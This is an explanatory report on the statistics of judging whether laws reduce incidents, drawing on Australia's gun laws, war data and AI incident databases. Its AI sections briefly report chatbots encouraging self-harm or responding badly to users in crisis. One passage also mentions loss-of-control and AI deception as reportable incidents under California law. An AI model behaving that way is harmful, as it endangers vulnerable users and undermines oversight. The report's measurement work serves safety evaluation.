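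Selective attention makes this worse. Suppose seven states pass laws that halve their incident rates, and each would otherwise average four incidents a year. In a given year, about one of the seven will have no incidents. Legislators elsewhere are likely to hear about that state and expect their own law to end all incidents.

### Australia's gun laws and 22 years without a mass shooting

The best-known argument from a long period without incidents concerns Australian gun law. On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people and wounded 23 at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, required registration and locked storage, and set up a buyback of the banned weapons. The University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018) estimates that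 more than a million firearms were destroyed, perhaps a third of those in private hands.

In the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, Australia had 13 shootings in which at least five people died, not counting the perpetrator. In the next 22 years it had none. Some researchers and members of the gun lobby argued that mass shootings are rare anyway, so the gap could be due to chance. Chapman, Stewart and colleagues tested this in *Fatal firearm incidents before and after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement* (2018) and put the odds against such a gap occurring by chance at 200,000 to one.

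*Poisson point processes, mass shootings and clumping* (2019) reruns Chapman and colleagues' computer code and explains each step. The record has 210 months before the change and 260 after. If the rate had been constant, about 5.8 of the 13 shootings would be expected before the change and 7.2 after. Chapman and colleagues compared this constant-rate model with one that allows a different rate in each period, and converted the difference in fit into a p-value of 0.0000047, or about 1 in 210,000. That conversion uses a formula for large samples, so they also simulated 20 million histories with a constant rate, which gave a p-value of 0.0000069, or about 1 in 145,000.

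The conditional test, which takes the total number of events as given, produces a less extreme figure. If the rate was constant, the probability that all 13 shootings fell in the first 18 of the 40 years is

(18/40)^13 = 0.000031, or about 1 in 32,000.

Using the exact months gives (210/470)^13, or about 1 in 35,000.

The gap between 32,000 and 200,000 arises mainly because the simulations let the total number of shootings vary, while every history in the conditional test has exactly 13. Almost half of the simulated histories contain fewer than 13 shootings, so they cannot count as equal to the actual record in extremity, even if every shooting falls before the law. Histories with more than 13 shootings can count, but they are less likely to have all of them on one side. The large-sample formula accounts for the rest of the gap, apart from rounding.

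If we treat the old rate as exactly known, we would expect about 16 shootings after the law, and the chance of none is e^(−16.1), or 1 in 10 million, a far more extreme result. In all of these calculations, luck alone is an implausible explanation if the rate was otherwise constant, but an evaluator who quotes such a figure should name the test used.

None of these figures is the probability that the law did nothing. Philip Alpers, one of the researchers, told the University of Sydney that "the odds against this hypothesis are 200,000 to one", but turning a p-value into such odds requires a prior. A Bayes factor is more useful here. Given the total of 13, the record is about 67 times as probable if the rate halved as if it stayed the same, and about 7,800 times as probable if the rate fell by 90%. Someone who initially gave a halving a 10% chance and no change a 90% chance would, using the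 factor of 67, raise the chance of a halving to 88%. These factors measure the evidence for a fall in the rate, whatever caused it.

### What the critics dispute

Critics have questioned which events should count. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* (Langmann, 2025) notes that most researchers set the threshold for a mass shooting at four deaths and some at three, and finds no clear reason for choosing five. *Mass shootings and firearm control* (Bricknell, Lemieux and Prenzler, 2020) uses a broader description that includes several victims being wounded as well as deaths. Choosing the threshold after looking at the data can make a small difference look large.

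Langmann counts four further mass shootings in Australia since Chapman's studies appeared. A lower threshold would probably add events to the earlier period too, but suppose the evaluator adds only those four and the later attack at Bondi Beach. The record is then 13 shootings before the law and 5 in the 354 months from the law to the end of 2025. The rate after the law is still 77% lower, and the conditional test gives a probability of about 1 in 360. The choice of definition therefore affects the size of the fall but doesn't account for all of it.

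Langmann also argues that six of the 13 shootings could have involved any type of firearm and that five others involved types that the law did not ban. If so, the ban could have prevented only two of the 13. This is a serious objection to the claim that the ban on rapid-fire weapons caused the fall. But it also makes the later absence of shootings harder to explain, since about 14 of the 16 expected shootings should have happened despite the ban. Something else must have reduced them. Possible causes include registration, storage rules, stricter licensing and changes unrelated to the law.

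He adds that Britain had five mass shootings with at least four victims in the 37 years before it banned semi-automatic rifles and four in the 36 years after, a difference that is not statistically significant. The British record is much weaker evidence than the Australian one. The 95% interval for the British rate ratio runs from 0.16 to 3.8, so the ban could have prevented most mass shootings or none.

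Samara McPhedran raised a different problem in The Conversation's *Regulating people, not just guns, might explain Australia's decline in mass shootings*. The shootings may have clustered in one unusual decade, perhaps because of economic hardship, and the later gap may be a return to the normal conditions before 1987. The dates give this some support, since only two of the 13 shootings happened in the eight years from 1979 to 1986, and the other 11 happened between June 1987 and April 1996. If those eight years are the right baseline for the 260-month gap, the chance that both of their shootings would fall in the first 96 of the combined 356 months is (96/356)^2, or about 7%.

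Chapman and colleagues checked whether the shootings were clustered in time. For each window length from 1 to 18 months, they found the largest number of shootings in any window of that length and compared it with simulated random histories. The strongest sign of clustering was four shootings within seven months, all in 1987. In the simulations, 4.9% of histories had that many in a seven-month window. After correcting for having tried 18 window lengths, the p-value was 0.095, so they did not reject the assumption that the shootings were independent.

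That reply deals with copycat attacks better than with McPhedran's argument. A test with windows of up to 18 months is poorly suited to detecting a rise in the rate that lasts nine years, and with 13 events it has little power anyway. Short bursts of shootings would not make luck a plausible explanation either. Counting the four shootings of 1987 as one event leaves ten events, and the conditional probability is still about 1 in 3,200. It would exceed 5% only if the 13 shootings represented as few as three independent bursts. A rise lasting several years is harder to dismiss. If the rate rose around 1987 for reasons unrelated to gun law, it could also have fallen around 1996 for such reasons. However, McPhedran's baseline leaves out the worst nine years, which is also a choice made after seeing the data.

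Governments passed the law in response to Port Arthur, so the period before it was bound to end with a mass shooting, which raises the problem of regression to the mean. Leaving that shooting out changes the conditional probability from 1 in 35,000 to 1 in 16,000. The correction is small because the other 12 shootings are spread over many years. If there were only three events on record, removing the one that prompted the law could change the conclusion.

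A fall in incidents after a law could also continue an earlier decline. Ramchand and Saunders review the evidence on suicides, homicides and mass shootings in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, and note that such incidents were already becoming less common before 1996. They still find the strongest evidence consistent with the claim that the agreement reduced mass shootings. The 13 dates show no decline in shootings of that size before the law, with six in 1979–1987 and seven from 1988 until the law.

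More data did not make the cause easier to identify. *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013*, an earlier study from Chapman's group, found that the yearly decline in all firearm deaths sped up from 3% before the law to 4.9% after it. But suicides and homicides without firearms went from rising by 2.1% a year to falling by 1.4%, an even larger change. The study concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the law had caused the change in firearm deaths. The long absence of mass shootings is good evidence that their rate fell, but there is less evidence about why, because they have no similar comparison.

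### The record since 2018

Australia's period without mass shootings ended later in 2018, when a man in Osmington, Western Australia, killed six members of his family. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Fortune (2025) called it Australia's deadliest mass shooting since Port Arthur. According to The Straits Times' *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026), the accused, a father and son, used powerful firearms they had obtained legally.

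Chapman (2026) counts these two attacks as the only mass shootings of their size in the 30 years since Port Arthur. He now puts the threshold at four deaths, down from five in the 2018 letter, but reports the same 13 shootings before the agreement. With two shootings in the 354 months to the end of 2025, the rate is 91% lower than before the agreement. The 95% interval for the reduction is 60% to 99%, and the conditional probability is about 1 in 8,400.

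Bondi therefore does not overturn the finding that mass shootings became rarer, but it shows that they had not stopped, an impression that a count of zero can give. The Business Times' *Australia to buy back guns, toughen laws after Bondi massacre* (2026) quotes the home affairs minister telling parliament that Australia now has more firearms than before Port Arthur. Having fewer guns overall therefore cannot explain why mass shootings remained rare for so long, although the types of weapon and the rules for owning them might.

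In January 2026 Australia's parliament passed another law, with a national buyback and stricter licence checks. Evaluators of this law have a baseline of only two shootings in almost 30 years. Even if Australia never has another mass shooting, about 102 years would have to pass before the conditional test reached the one-sided 5% level. The 1996 law was easier to evaluate because mass shootings had been frequent before it.

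### Years without a catastrophe

Some AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose the risk of one is 1% a year without a law, and the law either halves the risk or does nothing. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.995^10, or 95.1%, if the law works, and 0.99^10, or 90.4%, if it doesn't. The quiet decade favours the halved risk by a factor of only

0.951/0.904 = 1.05,

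which moves even odds to 51%. It would take about 200 quiet years to reach the factor of 2.7 that a single quiet year gave the state with two expected incidents. To reject an unchanged 1% risk at the 5% level would take almost 300.

A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than many quiet years, but still not conclusive. In any year, a catastrophe is twice as likely if the law had no effect as if it halved the risk. One catastrophe would therefore offset the evidence from about 138 quiet years. Starting from even odds, though, it would raise the probability that the law had no effect only to 67%, because catastrophes can still happen when the risk is halved.

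Years without incidents are stronger evidence against a high risk than against a low one. If the yearly risk was 20% without the law and the law would cut it to 10% if it worked, a decade without incidents would be 3.2 times as likely if the law worked as if it had no effect. But a critic who thought the risk was tiny all along would also have expected no incidents. The record is therefore evidence against a 20% risk that continued despite the law, but it can't show whether the law reduced the risk or the risk was small to begin with.

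Researchers who study war have faced the same problem over a much longer period. There have been relatively few large wars between states since the Second World War, a pattern scholars call the long peace. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether this shows a real change, using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths (the deadliest quarter of the wars), whether or not great powers fought in it. The rate of large wars roughly halved, from one every 6.2 years in 1823–1939 (19 wars) to one every 12.8 years in 1940–2003 (5 wars).

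Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed by keeping the years in which wars began and drawing the size of each war at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the long peace. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years from 2003 to become statistically significant, or only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all after 2003. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gave the range as 100 to 140 years.

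The 62% is how often an unchanging world would have such a peaceful stretch at some point in its history. That is the right comparison if people noticed the lull first and chose its starting date afterwards. If someone had named 1940 in advance, the conditional test would give a one-sided p-value of about 10%, which is lower but still not significant. A law's effective date has an advantage here because the statute fixes it before anyone sees the later record.

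Clauset concludes that the danger of war may have changed but cannot have changed dramatically. The sizes of wars add to the uncertainty. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, explains that a few extreme wars dominate the death toll, so a single war can sharply raise the average. If AI catastrophes follow a similar pattern, a comparison of total harm before and after a law could depend mostly on which period happened to contain the worst catastrophe.

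Clauset told Nautilus that the wait might be shorter if a model included where wars took place, who fought in them, and why. For AI catastrophes, the corresponding information would include precursors, which are more frequent and less harmful events that can lead to a catastrophe.

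## Does a rise in reported incidents mean that a law has failed?

A rise in reported incidents doesn't show that a law has failed. People may be using AI systems more, or a larger share of incidents may be reported. A law that requires companies to report incidents can raise the count even while it reduces harm. To find out how the incident rate changed, an evaluator has to estimate how much use and reporting changed, and for AI both estimates are rough.

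### Three factors in one count

The number of reported incidents is a product of three factors:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting probability.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts mix these factors together. Suppose a law cuts the true incident rate by 30% while the use of AI agents doubles and the reporting probability rises from 20% to 60%:

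| | Before the law | After the law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent use | 50 million | 100 million | 2 |
| Incidents per million hours | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 140 | 1.4 |
| Reporting probability | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 84 | 4.2 |

If use would have doubled without the law, 200 incidents would have happened, so the law prevented 60. An opponent of the law could still truthfully say that reported incidents had more than quadrupled.

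A law can change all three factors. Testing requirements may lower the rate per hour, and a developer that delays a product lowers exposure. A law could also raise exposure by making customers more willing to trust AI agents. If this added trust were the only reason use doubled in the example, only 100 incidents would have happened without the law, so the law would have caused 40 more incidents even though it made each hour of use safer.

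Reporting can also get worse. Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that the prospect of fines can deter companies from reporting voluntarily to a regulator. Suppose that use stays the same, the true incident rate rises by 30%, and the probability that an incident is reported falls from 60% to 20%. The reported count then falls by 57%, so a law that made incidents more frequent would appear to have reduced them.

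To recover the rate ratio, an evaluator divides the change in the count by the changes in the other two factors:

rate ratio = 4.2/(2 × 3) = 0.7.

This method is only as accurate as the evaluator's estimates of those changes. If the reporting probability rose between twofold and fourfold, the rate ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.05. The law might have nearly halved the incident rate or slightly increased it, and recording more incidents would not narrow that range.

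Better reporting can explain only a limited increase, however, because the reporting probability cannot exceed 100%. If 20% of incidents were reported at first, better reporting could multiply the count by five at most. If use also doubled, the two together could explain up to a tenfold rise. A larger rise would mean that the incident rate per hour of use had gone up.

### When the reporting duty begins with the law

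Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass before it enters a public record. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it, and then a database must pick up the report and judge it to be within its scope. If 80% of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only 26% would enter the record. Raising each pass rate to 90% would double that share to 53%, so modest increases in several pass rates can greatly increase the count.

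Even companies don't detect all of their own incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A law that made companies monitor their systems more closely would probably reveal incidents that nobody had noticed.

Companies also know about incidents that they don't publish. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The responsible organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 of them (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues think the database probably under-represents incidents that companies find and fix quietly. One reason companies keep quiet, according to McGregor (2026) in *Notes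 for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, is that documenting harms from their own products creates records that plaintiffs' lawyers can obtain in court. McGregor founded the database and had hoped that companies would contribute to it.

Even one voluntary disclosure can greatly increase the number of recorded incidents. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues then used a language model to count the cases in the AI Incident Database in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, one about OpenAI's figures and one about chatbot personas designed to promote harm. Their separate estimate of how many such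 conversations took place rose by a factor of only 1.7. A legal duty to report could have a similar effect, since it would also add to the record information that companies already hold.

A new duty to report incidents also leaves the evaluator without comparable data from before the law. For example, the US Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Figures from before the order have to come from another source, such as news stories or police records, with its own definition of a crash and its own probability that a crash is reported.

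An interrupted time series cannot solve this problem, because the jump in reporting happens on the same date as any immediate effect of the law. In the worked example, a model with the correct hours of use would estimate a level change of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which would imply that the law had more than doubled the incident rate.

Legislators could avoid some of this by starting the reporting duty a year or two before the safety duties. Evaluators would then have earlier data from the same reporting system, although reporting might still improve during that period as companies learned the rules. Evaluators could also reconstruct the earlier record from what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, if companies have kept those records and are willing to share them. Without either source of earlier data, the new reports can show how the rate changed in the years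 after the law, but not whether it changed when the law took effect.

Few jurisdictions have a general duty to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California mandated AI-specific reporting, with New York to follow in 2027. They are right to include California, but they describe its law loosely, as covering catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A loss of control that injures one person also counts, though this is far below catastrophic scale, and so do some cases of deception that harm nobody.

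Their list is also too short if "AI-specific" includes narrower duties. Wei and Heim count China, which since 2023 has required providers of generative AI services to report illegal content to the government. The Standing General Order, which covers one kind of AI system, would also count. These duties produce records of very different events, so an evaluator could not use Chinese reports of illegal content as a baseline for critical safety incidents in California.

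### What the AI incident databases count

Because official reporting is so new, most evaluators will have to rely on databases built from news stories. Volunteers submit mainly news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what qualifies. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, and that it favours English-language media and highly visible incidents. A small number of people also do much of the collecting. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions they counted.

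Editors are adding entries faster than the yearly totals suggest. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and the editions published the following February, May and August (Atherton, 2026) list 108, 109 and 148, for a total of 466 in twelve months. But these entries are grouped by when editors added them, not when the incidents happened, and the editors' interests affect the counts. The latest batch includes at least 15 entries about Kosovo, because reports of AI-generated videos around its election led Atherton to look for earlier cases there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

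The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and classify news stories in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 incidents a year, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

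Much of the difference comes from how the monitor works. It groups articles in a four-day window, so a story that resurfaces weeks later can become a new entry, and it includes articles about general patterns. Mengesha and colleagues found 8 matching entries on chatbots and self-harm in the United States for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries rose almost tenfold while distinct cases tripled, and with so few cases, even that smaller rise could be chance.

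OECD's *AIM* (2025) records both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026, including a bank chief's warning about job losses and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. An evaluator who did not filter out the hazards would count opinions as well as harms.

A third source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, has no separate yearly count. It uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The tracker therefore has the same gaps as the database, and a rise in its figures does not independently confirm a rise in the database's. The OECD monitor is only partly independent of the database, because it probably draws on many of the same news stories.

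The tracker is more useful for showing what kinds of incident make up the total. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Many of these are scams and fake political videos, which have little to do with the catastrophic risks that California's law addresses. A wave of celebrity deepfakes could raise the total without providing any evidence about that law's effect.

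### Dividing by exposure

Of the three factors, exposure looks the easiest to correct for. If use had tripled while the AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 55%, and reporting had stayed the same, the rate ratio would be 1.55/3, or 0.52.

The answer depends on how the evaluator measures use. Suppose that the number of people using AI agents doubles, each person uses them for three times as many hours, and incidents triple. The rate per person has risen by 50%, but the rate per hour has halved. Hours are the better measure if each hour brings a new opportunity for harm, while the number of people is better if the main danger comes when someone first starts using an agent and doesn't yet understand it.

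Another denominator is the total volume of AI news. According to the OECD monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of that total. Using this share partly corrects for media attention, but it is a poor measure of safety. If reported incidents rise by 50% while AI news doubles, the share falls by 25%, even if all the extra news is about company earnings.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more careful method for comparing two periods. The analyst first defines who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what time. The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in each period, from direct measurements if they exist and otherwise from partial sources or expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Otherwise, the two trends place the problem in one of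 four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They use estimates of weekly users and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to calculate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's published tests, they estimate that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds, but the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%, a rate ratio of about 0.56.

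Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating" with a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The result depends more on OpenAI than the number of sources suggests. Because the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses, most errors in the number of users cancel out of the ratio of harm to exposure. That ratio therefore rests largely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models on difficult test conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues apply to every company's chatbots. If other chatbots improved less, the true rate fell by less than they estimate.

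The estimated share of bad responses fell from 60% to 20% in August 2025, when OpenAI released its GPT-5 model. If a chatbot law had taken effect that month, an evaluator could easily have credited it with the drop.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If a database records 20% of incidents in each of two years, the ratio of its counts equals the true ratio. But the share of incidents that is reported must stay the same, and a new reporting duty is meant to change it. Their method therefore works best for periods in which no such duty begins. They acknowledge that the available data would be hard to fit to the dates of a policy.

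For deliberate misuse, even exposure is hard to define. For fraud, it would be the number of people scammers tried to deceive, but scammers don't publish that number and failed attempts often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues leave AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified.

### Correcting for late reports

Although new reporting duties can make a law look worse, delays in reporting can have the opposite effect. The most recent months in a database are the least complete, and for a new law these are the months after it took effect.

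Incidents can enter the AI Incident Database months after they happen. Of the first 122 entries in its batch for May to July 2026, 119 have a date. Only 41 of those incidents happened in those three months, while 47 happened before 2026. Stanford HAI warns that the database keeps revising its totals for past years, so the count of 362 incidents for 2025 will probably rise.

The usual correction divides the current count by the share of incidents that normally arrive by this stage. Suppose a database typically finds half of a year's incidents by the end of that year. It eventually recorded 40 incidents for the year before a law, and at the end of the first year after the law it has 20. The rate appears to have halved, but the corrected count is

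20/0.5 = 40,

which means no change.

This correction assumes that reporting delays have stayed the same. If the law sets reporting deadlines and 90% of incidents now arrive by the end of the year, the corrected count is 20/0.9, or about 22, and incidents really have fallen by almost half. The evaluator may not know which correction is right until several years have passed. The correction also magnifies chance variation. A complete count of 40 has a standard error of about 6.3, but doubling an incomplete count of 20 gives a standard error of about 8.9, even if the evaluator knows the share exactly.

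A simpler approach is to compare each year's count as it stood at the end of that year, using a saved copy of the database for the year before the law. This avoids estimating the reporting delay, but it also fails if delays have changed, as they would if an editor decided to search for old cases in one country.

### Severe incidents and overlapping records

Counting only incidents that are hard to hide, such as fatal ones, also limits the effect of reporting. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen each year, 50 of them fatal, and that the record contains 20% of all incidents but 95% of the fatal ones. Better reporting could multiply the recorded total by five, but it could raise the number of recorded fatal incidents by only about 5%.

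Counting only fatal incidents would leave a much smaller sample of about 48 a year, barely more than the 46 per period that an evaluator needs to detect a halving. A law may also affect fatal incidents differently from minor ones, so the result might not apply to the rest.

Deaths are hard to hide, but an AI system's part in one may go unnoticed. One entry that the AI Incident Database added in mid-2026 concerns a July 2025 suicide that followed conversations with ChatGPT. If a law makes doctors, police or families more likely to ask about chatbots, the number of deaths recorded as involving AI could rise even if the danger has not changed.

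The threshold should also be something people can judge consistently, such as a death, a hospital stay or a stated financial loss. Two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Repository, and their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but a law's apparent effect on "severe" incidents could depend on who rated them.

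Keeping an old reporting system running after a new one begins offers a more direct check. The evaluator can compare the old system's counts before and after the law, and use the overlap between the two systems to estimate how much each one misses. Suppose that, after a law, a news database contains 30 incidents, companies report 40, and 20 appear in both. The database has caught 20 of the 40 that companies reported, or half. If it also caught half of all incidents, the total is about

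30/0.5 = 60.

This method, known as capture–recapture, assumes that appearing in one record doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. AI incidents would often violate that assumption. A dramatic failure is more likely both to attract journalists and to meet a legal definition, and a published company report can itself become news. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The calculation also gives the reporting probability only for the period after the law, so the evaluator would need two reasonably independent sources from before the law to estimate the earlier probability.

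Overlapping reporting systems can capture most incidents, as they do in aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of the reports come from one central system, and the rest come from at least ten others. With coverage that high, better reporting could raise the count by no more than about 10%, so a doubling of reported collisions would mean that collisions had become more common.

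## What have before-and-after tests on AI incident data found so far?

Researchers have published very few tests of whether a rule changed the number of AI incidents, and none gives a reliable estimate for an AI safety law. The broadest study covers 39 events and two kinds of incident. The only significant fall reported in that study followed a change in TikTok's policy, and that result looks fragile. Many of the tests used so few incidents that even a law that eliminated such incidents would probably not have produced a significant result.

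### Seventeen events in the history of self-driving cars

Sophia Abraham and colleagues published that attempt in April 2026 as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They mainly aimed to sort kinds of AI incident into phases, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", as epidemiologists do with diseases, and they put their tests of laws and other events in the appendices. For autonomous vehicles, they used 75 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025. Of those 128 months, 57% had no incident, and none had more than four.

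The 17 events were eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three new deployments. For each one, Abraham and colleagues compared the average monthly level of incidents in the six months before it with the six months after it. They used a t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages, and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. They measured changes in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about 0.87 incidents a month. The last column converts their results into incidents:

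| Event | Change in standard deviations | Approximate change over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, May 2016 | +0.84 | 4 more |
| First federal policy on automated vehicles, September 2016 | −1.17 | 6 fewer |
| Second federal policy, September 2017 | +1.97 | 10 more |
| Fatal Uber crash, March 2018 | −0.68 | 4 fewer |
| Uber suspends testing, March 2018 | −0.68 | 4 fewer |
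| Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco, March 2022 | +0.37 | 2 more |
| Cruise pauses operations, October 2023 | +0.37 | 2 more |

All seven have a corrected p-value of 0.705, and none of the 17 events was followed by a statistically significant change in incidents. The directions of change also look random. Abraham and colleagues expected eight events to reduce incidents and nine to increase them. Incidents showed no clear change after three events, and moved in the expected direction after only six of the other 14.

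They describe this null result as "substantively informative rather than methodologically problematic". In their view, companies react to a serious crash so quickly that the following six months contain both the shock and the response. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days of its fatal crash. That may well have happened at Uber, but the test can't show it because the crash and the suspension fell in the same month. Both events therefore have the same before and after periods, and necessarily the same result.

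### Could the vehicle tests have found an effect?

An average six-month window in this record contains about 3.5 incidents, but an evaluator needs about 46 per period to detect a halving. With the exact test for two counts, the smallest result that is significant at the two-sided 5% level is six incidents before an event and none after it. Only about one window in seven would contain six or more incidents by chance, so the test would usually miss the effect of a law that ended all incidents immediately. It would detect a halving only about 3% of the time.

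Correcting for multiple tests makes statistical significance even harder to reach. Under the version of the correction that Abraham and colleagues cite, a single real effect among 17 events would need an uncorrected p-value below about 0.0009. In the exact test, that requires at least 12 incidents before the event if none follow it. Their t-test reaches significance more easily with small counts, but it assumes that monthly values roughly follow a bell curve, which a series of zeros and ones does not.

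The null result is therefore almost no evidence about whether regulation works, because useless rules, effective rules, or the rapid response that Abraham and colleagues describe could each have produced it.

Overlapping windows make the individual results even harder to interpret. June to August 2016 counts as after the Tesla crash but before the first federal policy. A cluster of incidents that summer would make the crash look harmful and the policy look helpful, even if neither had any effect. The two federal policies in the table are also weak tests of what a binding law could do, because both were guidance documents.

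The tests don't properly account for exposure either, because the mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the database recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall slightly, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, and the data are consistent with a constant rate per mile, but some of the incidents happened outside California.

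The direction of the long-term trend depended on how they dated incidents. Using the date of each incident, they found a rise of about 44% every 37 months. They mention that counting by report date had shown a decline.

### News stories and mandatory crash reports

The paper by Abraham and colleagues is most useful for evaluating laws because it compares two records of the same technology from January 2019 to February 2025. One is California's crash reports, which companies must file within ten days, and the other is the news-based counts from the AI Incident Database. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span 74.) The state recorded up to 22 collisions in any month, while the database recorded at most four incidents.

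The two series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the news-based series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation only to 0.20, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to assign every month to a phase. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

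Some of this mismatch comes from small numbers and not from journalists' choices. The monthly news-based counts have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. A Poisson count with a constant rate would already have a variance of 0.62, so real changes in the rate can explain only about 0.13 of the 0.75. Even if those changes followed the collisions perfectly, the correlation would be only about

√(0.13/0.75) = 0.42.

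The observed correlation is well below that limit, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so media selection and the database's wider geographical coverage probably lower it too. A law that reduced collisions in California could easily produce no visible change in the news-based count.

Cruise was suspended in October 2023 after one of its robotaxis struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the state's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and Abraham and colleagues' break-finding algorithm detected the change without the date as an input. In the news-based record, however, incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations, which they attribute to a surge in media coverage.

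The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because the rise amounts to about two incidents over six months, which chance could easily produce. The rise also covers every company, while the fall covers only Cruise. Cruise's collisions stopped because its cars stopped driving, not because the cars became safer. Still, the state's data show that an evaluator can quickly detect a large effect when a company has several reportable events a month and must report them all.

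### Twenty-two events and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues ran similar tests on 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They compared the three months before with the three months after each of 22 events, including state laws, platform policies and international declarations.

Instead of testing the counts directly, they first built a model that predicts each month's incidents from a time trend, the popularity of eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Google searches for "deepfake". They then tested whether the gap between actual and predicted incidents, on a logarithmic scale, changed after each event. A positive change means that incidents rose relative to the prediction. They highlight these results:

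| Event | Change in standard deviations | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes, September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection challenge, December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake laws, January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update, August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
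| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

From these results they conclude that early action by platforms worked, while broad laws and declarations failed because they could not reach anonymous users.

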